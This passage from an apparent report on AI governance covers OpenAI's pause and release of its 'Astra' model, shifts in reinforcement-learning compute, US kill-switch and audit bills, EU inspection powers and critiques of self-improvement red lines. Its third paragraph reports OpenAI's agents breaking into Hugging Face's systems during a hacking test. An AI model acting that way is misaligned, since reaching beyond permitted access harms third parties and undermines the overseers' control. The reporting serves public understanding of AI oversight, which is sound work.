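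Among the plans to stop superintelligence, the closest threshold to this one is the cyber capability listed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards while a model at this level is still in development, which is much milder than a halt. The company paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

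In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. Total use for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so a rival measuring the data centres' electricity would probably not have noticed the cut. Pausing work on one dangerous model may therefore speed up work on others.

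### How governments reacted

An accident in July had already drawn Washington's attention. While taking a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. A second bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

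The August announcement led to a review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the Trump administration examined Astra before release under a voluntary framework, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so neither the Chinese government nor a small American developer can know what finding would make the US government object. Five Democratic senators had already complained about opaque standards in a letter described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

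US lawmakers have continued to press for firmer measures. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for mandatory standards and independent testing. By December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). In August, the European Union gained powers to inspect models, fine their makers and restrict access to its market, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But the inspections are for models due for release in the EU, so a company could avoid them by keeping a model for its own research.

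METR pointed out that Anthropic may also have passed its own threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects recursive self-improvement to become a concern when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic judged that this had not happened, but with less confidence than before.

The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's risk categories without an outside evaluator when the company released GPT-5.5. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a company has crossed the line. It also suggests a more concrete line, based on the roughly two months a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, will accept. If time horizons on METR's test tasks keep growing at their current rate, they will reach two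 working months around December 2027, three months before Tamarack's research becomes fully autonomous.
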